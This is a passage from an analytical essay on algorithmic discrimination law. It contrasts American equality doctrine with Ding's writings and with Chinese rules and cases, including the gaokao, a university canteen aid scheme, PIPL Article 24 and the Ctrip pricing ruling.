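Ho and Xiang recommended relying instead on government contracting cases, in which courts had allowed explicit racial adjustments where a public body had strong evidence that it had contributed to the discrimination it wanted to correct. If Michigan could show that its preference for graduates' children had disadvantaged minority applicants by 20 points on average, that might justify a 20-point bonus. The size of such a remedy would be explicit, unlike that of the one Ding defended, and limited by the evidence. Ho and Xiang acknowledged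 that this approach would leave out much of the discrimination that no single institution had caused, and that the courts might change their position.

Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, replied that many corrections aren't discrimination. A designer who fixes unrepresentative data or redefines what a model should predict takes account of race without favouring anyone because of it. The designer also chooses among several possible models, none of them uniquely correct, so a person rejected by the final model can't claim that he was entitled to a different result.

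When Banks and colleagues reviewed the law in September 2026, the courts hadn't settled this disagreement, but the Supreme Court had moved further toward anti-classification. In Louisiana v. Callais, decided in April, the Court narrowed the Voting Rights Act's protection against electoral maps that weaken minority votes, and told courts to focus on present-day intentional discrimination. In June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that federal guidance on disparate impact in employment was unconstitutional, partly because the guidance pressed employers to make decisions based on race. That opinion doesn't bind the courts, and the disparate impact rule that began with Griggs remains part of employment law.

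Banks and colleagues reject a colour-blind reading of the Constitution but warn that courts could extend it to software. An employer might find that its screening model selects white applicants much more often than black ones, and retrain it to narrow the gap. A court could then hold that the retraining was itself racial discrimination. Ho and Xiang had warned in 2020 that this kind of legal risk could lead public bodies to ignore bias in their algorithms.

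## From Ding's lessons for China to its rules on automated decisions

Ding ends the 2017 article with lessons for China. Since every algorithm contains a value judgment, he wants people to keep examining those values. He writes that many Chinese algorithms hide discrimination and that interest groups manipulate some of them, but he names none.

He also warns against copying American doctrine. He argues that legal questions arise from a country's political history, so a reading of equality imported from abroad or based on a new science of algorithms may not suit China. Yan Tian, a Peking University scholar of employment discrimination, had taken a similar view in *反就业歧视法的一般理论* (2014) ("A General Theory of Employment Discrimination Law"). Yan noted that China has neither American-style judicial review nor America's history of racial discrimination, and he borrowed the structure of the American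 debate instead of its rules.

### Why Ding would keep the gaokao

Ding applies the warning to university admissions. He argues that individualized review worked in the United States partly because applicants trusted universities enough not to suspect large-scale corruption. Chinese universities lack that trust, so even if their staff judged talent and character honestly, the public might not believe it. In a note, he cites the American judge Richard Posner, who advised developing countries to rely more on fixed rules because discretion gives officials room for corruption. Ding admits that the gaokao has many faults, but he thinks that it sustains public belief in fair education and that abandoning it would be disastrous.

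Ding was too generous to American universities. In 2019 federal prosecutors charged 50 people over a scheme in which wealthy parents paid for falsified test scores and bribed sports coaches to get their children admitted. Chinese policy moved in the direction he favoured. The Ministry of Education ended autonomous admissions in 2020 and replaced them with a programme in which the gaokao counts for at least 85 percent of an applicant's score. There is no evidence linking that decision to his article.

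The gaokao isn't neutral either. Universities divide their places among the provinces, so a candidate's chances depend partly on where she is registered. The ministry's rules have also let provinces add up to 20 points for some ethnic-minority candidates, including those from border, mountain and pastoral areas. Ding credits the gaokao with keeping the public's trust, but it has included a published points bonus of the kind the Supreme Court rejected in Gratz.

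Ding doesn't discuss these points, and they complicate his defence of hidden preferences. If people trust the gaokao because anyone can check a score against a published rule, a concealed preference would damage that trust. He could reply that concealment suits countries where people trust universities, and that openness is better elsewhere. But discovering a hidden preference could destroy the trust that concealment depends on.

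### Canteen cards and useful opacity

Ding favours transparency in general, because it lets the public take part and makes abuse harder. But he thinks an opaque algorithm can sometimes do good. His example is that some Chinese universities decide which students need financial help by looking at what they spend in the canteen. He says this finds poor students fairly effectively and spares them from competing in public over who is poorest.

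Nanjing University of Science and Technology introduced such a scheme in 2016. Its education foundation examined about two months of canteen records for more than 16,000 undergraduates. It looked for students who ate there about 60 times a month or more and spent no more than 420 yuan, or roughly 7 yuan a meal. After checking a first list, it added money to the meal cards of 301 students who hadn't applied. The payments ranged from 11.63 to 340.53 yuan.

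The meal count excludes well-off students who spend little in the canteen because they eat in restaurants, but it also excludes some poor students. A student who eats 65 meals at 6 yuan spends 390 yuan and qualifies. One who skips breakfast to save money and eats 50 meals at the same price doesn't qualify, despite spending only 300 yuan. The foundation had to decide which patterns of card payments indicate poverty, and Ding wants people to examine this kind of value judgment.

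Secrecy could protect such a scheme from cheating. Suppose the university counts each payment as a meal and makes up the full difference between a student's spending and 420 yuan. A student who knew this could buy a 2-yuan bowl of rice 60 times, eat properly elsewhere and collect 300 yuan. But Chinese newspapers reported the Nanjing thresholds, and the foundation could still check its list for odd patterns.

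The students' dignity depended instead on keeping their names secret. A university can publish its rule and still keep the names of those it helps confidential. The American preferences that Ding defended were different because the public didn't know how large they were. His example therefore supports privacy for the people an algorithm helps much more than it supports hiding the algorithm. Secrecy also disadvantages the student who skips breakfast. She never applied, so she receives no refusal and may not know there is a decision to challenge. Letting students apply confidentially would help her without exposing anyone.

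Chinese scholars have proposed several positions between full disclosure and secrecy. Xu Feng, writing about automated investment advice in *人工智能算法黑箱的法律规制* (2019), argued that disclosure should be the exception, but that people should have a right to fair algorithms. They mostly need a short explanation of an algorithm's assumptions, logic, limits and risks, and regulators can add filing requirements, testing and outside supervision. Under this approach, the Nanjing foundation could say that it uses meal counts and spending without giving the exact thresholds.

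Shen Weiwei was more sceptical in *算法透明原则的迷思* (2019). He thought transparency was usually neither feasible nor necessary for controlling algorithms in advance, and preferred to hold their operators accountable afterwards. That works for a customer who notices an unfair charge, but it works badly for the student whom the canteen scheme missed, unless someone else audits the results.

Qiu Yaokun gives a reason to worry less about cheating. In *法社会学视角下的算法规避及其规制* (2023), he argues that most people don't try to evade algorithms, and that a little evasion usefully limits the power of those who run them. But people are more tempted to cheat for a cash payment than to evade most algorithms, so a university might reasonably keep its exact thresholds private.

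### Ding's turn to regulation by scenario

Ding returned to these questions in *论算法的法律规制* (2020; published in English in 2022 as *On the Legal Regulation of Algorithms*). He gives four reasons why disclosure may fail: it may be technically impossible, tell people nothing useful, help users game the system, or infringe intellectual property. These objections are practical, whereas in the 2017 article he valued concealment for its effect on social peace.

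Ding also sees three difficulties with rules against algorithmic discrimination. The first is that some discrimination doesn't come from machines. If managers have long favoured men, a model trained on their decisions may do the same, but withdrawing the model would only hand the choice back to the managers. The second is that neutrality about status is impossible. This extends his 2017 argument about race. A lender that deletes sex from its data still has to decide how to treat career breaks, which are more common among women. The third is that social equality is hard to achieve through such rules. Even a perfectly even-handed admissions program can't make up for years of unequal schooling.

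Ding proposes regulating algorithms by scenario. The law would set specific rules on disclosure, data rights and discrimination according to who uses an algorithm, whom it affects and in what field. This fits his Chinese examples well, since a national examination may need published scores and cut-offs, while a hardship fund may need to protect its recipients' names.

Knowing the scenario doesn't resolve the dispute Ding began with, however. Bakke, Gratz and Grutter shared a scenario by any ordinary description, since all three concerned American public universities choosing among applicants, but the judges still disagreed about what equality required. A regulator who knows the scenario can identify the interests at stake, but somebody still has to rank them.

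Ning Yuan offers a more definite test in *算法歧视的认定标准* (2022). Under this test, algorithmic discrimination requires a power relation in which the operator sorts people by inherent or hard-to-change traits, sets the rules alone, and leaves those people no freedom to exit. The operator must also have made a decision that treated people differently and left some worse off. It has a defence if it can show that the difference was reasonable. A search engine that merely reproduces society's prejudices doesn't meet the test, and charging loyal customers more doesn't always meet it.

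Ning's test would give courts something to apply, but it might miss much of what the disparate impact standard covers. For example, a hiring program that penalises career breaks does not sort anyone by sex. Whether it counted as discrimination under the test would depend on how broadly a court read the requirement to sort people by a hard-to-change trait.

### What the Chinese rules forbid

China has no single law on algorithmic discrimination. *Regulation of Algorithmic Decision-Making in China* (Wang, 2024) describes rules scattered across many laws and regulations that mainly address data governance. The most relevant rules differ considerably in what they do.

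| Rule | In force from | Main requirement | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Information Protection Law, art. 24 | November 2021 | Transparent decisions with fair and impartial results; no unreasonable differential treatment in price or other trading terms | Sets a general duty of fairness and polices trading terms |
| Algorithm recommendation provisions, arts. 18–20 | March 2022 | Special duties toward minors, older people and platform workers | Protects weaker groups |
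| Algorithm recommendation provisions, art. 21 | March 2022 | No unreasonable differential treatment of consumers based on preferences, trading habits or similar traits | Polices trading terms |
| Generative AI measures, art. 4 | August 2023 | Effective measures to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation, health and similar grounds | Comes closest to forbidding classifications |
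| Consumer protection regulations, art. 9 | July 2024 | No different prices for the same product on the same terms without the consumer's knowledge | Polices trading terms |
| Internet platform pricing rules | April 2026 | Limits on hidden price differences based on what platforms know about consumers, such as their willingness to pay | Polices trading terms |

Article 24 applies most broadly. The law defines automated decision-making as using a computer program to analyse people's habits, interests, or financial, health or credit status and make decisions based on the result. The canteen scheme would probably count, because it infers financial need from spending. An admissions policy that staff apply by hand would not count, although it is an algorithm in Ding's 2017 sense.

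The article also lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that greatly affects their interests, and refuse a decision made by automation alone. Its duty to ensure "fair and impartial" results could in principle cover disparate impact, but it sets no rule for which groups a court should compare or how large a difference matters. A woman rejected by a hiring program could invoke the article, but she would have to supply her own theory of equality.

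The recommendation provisions come closest to anti-subordination. Platforms must protect minors from harmful content and addiction, adapt services to older people's needs, and respect delivery workers' rights to pay and rest when software assigns their orders. Wang gives a reason older people might need such help, though she doesn't tie it to this rule. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, built its decision systems on data from people who use the internet a lot, so it may misjudge those who use it little. But these provisions set standards for how a platform treats each group. They don't require equal results between groups or provide for preferences in selection.

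The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, proposed a broader ban on "discriminatory or biased" user tags in its August 2021 draft of the provisions, but the final text bans only tags built on illegal or harmful content. *规范算法推荐 发展科技法理*, an official explanation of the provisions, nevertheless lists algorithmic discrimination among the problems that had drawn worldwide attention.

The final provisions also let users switch recommendations off. A Chinese article translated by CSIS, a research institute in Washington, called this a global first for rules on specific algorithms. The option helps someone who dislikes her news feed, but not a delivery worker, who can't switch off the program that assigns her orders.

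The generative AI measures contain the longest list of forbidden grounds, which includes age. In 2016 Ding had argued against extending discrimination law to age for the time being, but his argument concerned employers and the measures cover AI services offered to the public, so the two don't directly conflict. The state still sets an age limit for applicants to its own jobs. In 2025 it raised the usual upper limit for its national civil service examination from 35 to 38.

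A temporary campaign against abuses by online platforms came closest to combining a ban on classifications with price control. In November 2024 the Cyberspace Administration and three other bodies told platforms not to charge users different prices for the same goods because of their age, occupation or spending level. The permanent consumer regulations are narrower and forbid only price differences that customers don't know about. Concealment makes the practice unlawful under these regulations, whereas Ding thought it could make a preference in US affirmative action more acceptable.

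The variety of duties resembles Ding's regulation by scenario, but that isn't evidence that he shaped them. Other Chinese writers reached similar conclusions. One commentary, available in translation from CSIS, recommends matching regulation to the type and severity of the harm an algorithm causes.

### The Ctrip ruling

The best-known Chinese case about algorithmic pricing was decided using a much older legal idea. In July 2020 a customer named Hu booked a hotel room through the travel platform Ctrip for 2,889 yuan. Ctrip had promised "diamond" members like her a 15 percent discount, but at the hotel she found that its own price was 1,377.63 yuan. Ctrip refunded part of the difference and said it was only a platform, not a party to the booking contract.

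Hu sued, and the press called it a case of *shashu* (杀熟), literally "killing the familiar", the practice of using data on loyal customers to overcharge them. In July 2021 the Keqiao District Court in Shaoxing ruled for her. It found that Ctrip had promised a discount, failed to supervise its prices and shown her a false one, which amounted to fraud. Chinese consumer law sets the extra compensation for fraud at three times the price of the goods or service, but the court tripled only the 1,511.37-yuan difference between the two prices. It added the 243.37 yuan that Ctrip hadn't yet returned, for a total of 4,777.48 yuan.

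Hu won by comparing the price on her phone with the price at the hotel and with Ctrip's promise. She didn't need to show how Ctrip's software set the price, or that another customer had paid less. That made her case much easier to prove than discrimination would have been, but it limits where the ruling applies. A platform that charged women more than men might commit no fraud if it promised no discount and stated every price accurately.

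The ruling came four months before Article 24 took effect. Under that article, a similar customer could argue that the platform had treated her differently without good reason, even if it had made no false promise. She would need to know what other people paid, and the court would have to decide which reasons are good. It might accept a discount for new customers but reject a surcharge for loyal ones, although both can produce the same two prices.

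Hu's case also fits neither reading of equality well. The law gives frequent travellers no special protection as a class, and a diamond member isn't part of a subordinated group. Under Ning's test, the case probably wouldn't count as discrimination, because being a loyal customer isn't a fixed trait and Hu could have booked elsewhere.

### Two ideas of equality in Chinese employment law

The rules do not define what makes a difference in treatment unreasonable, but Chinese employment law offers two possible answers. Under the first, which Yan calls the mainstream idea of equality, an employer discriminates when it rejects people for reasons unrelated to how well they would do the job. He likens this idea to the American anti-classification reading. People who carry the hepatitis B virus relied on the mainstream idea in a campaign that began in 2003, arguing that they could work as well as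 anyone else and asking only for the chance to compete.

Yan recommends adding the second idea, which draws on Fiss and aims to raise the position of disadvantaged groups. He thinks it is necessary because the performance standard can't explain why an employer should ever give up some efficiency for equality. His clearest example is maternity leave. Even if social insurance pays a woman's wages while she is away, her employer still has to find and train a replacement. If only performance matters, the law has no good reason to stop that employer from hiring men instead.

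The same problem would arise if a hiring program correctly predicted that young women were more likely to take leave. Better data wouldn't remove the discrimination, because the prediction is already accurate. A court would need Yan's second idea to explain why the employer may not act on that prediction.

Yan's evidence also suggests that such programs would be hard to challenge. He collected 28 judgments in employment discrimination cases, 27 of which dealt with proof. In 7 of those the court relied on the employer's admission, and in 14 on evidence of its discriminatory words. The other 6 involved no direct evidence. A program that scores applicants produces no discriminatory remarks, so applicants would lose the kind of proof that these courts most often accepted. The right to an explanation in Article 24 might partly make up for this, if courts require explanations specific enough to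 show what counted against an applicant. The awards were also small, with 15 judgments giving an average of less than 6,000 yuan for emotional distress.

Yan finds support for his second idea in the Chinese constitution, which gives women special protection and treats work as a source of honour and civic standing. But the constitution also calls for distribution according to work, which favours the performance standard. Yan leaves open which idea will prevail. He looks to a long exchange between the public and the state to decide it, because the courts have little power to interpret the constitution.

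Mao and Guo apply a similar idea to algorithms in *迈向算法正义* ("Towards Algorithmic Justice", 2026). Like Ding, they think algorithmic discrimination reflects inequalities older than the technology. Ding sees this as a difficulty for anti-discrimination rules, but Mao and Guo see it as a reason to correct for those inequalities inside the algorithm. They would include protected traits in automated decisions, accept special treatment based on differences between groups, and give minorities more say in how the decisions work.

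The canteen scheme shows how this could improve accuracy. Suppose that, among equally poor students, women spend 380 yuan a month and men spend 440 because they eat more. A single threshold of 420 yuan would help the women and miss the men, whereas separate thresholds of 400 and 460 would reach both. Separate thresholds sort students by sex, which a strict anti-classification rule would forbid. They also depend on group averages, so a man with a small appetite would qualify more easily than a woman with a large one.

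The proposal is harder to carry out where people have good reason to hide the trait. The Personal Information Protection Law treats health and religious belief as sensitive information, which organisations may handle only for a specific and sufficiently necessary purpose, under strict protection and usually with separate consent. Much of the protection that hepatitis B carriers have won comes from keeping their health status from employers. Yan says the authorities restricted hepatitis B testing in recruitment for that purpose. An employer that wanted to check whether its software disadvantaged carriers would have to ask people whether they carried the virus.

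An outside auditor could hold that information instead, and Wang recommends adding algorithmic audits to the Chinese rules. The auditor would still need to know which groups to compare. *算法公平的类型构建与制度实现* (2024) finds China's norms on algorithmic fairness unsystematic and hard to apply. It proposes a list of protected traits that would change over time and give different traits different levels of protection.
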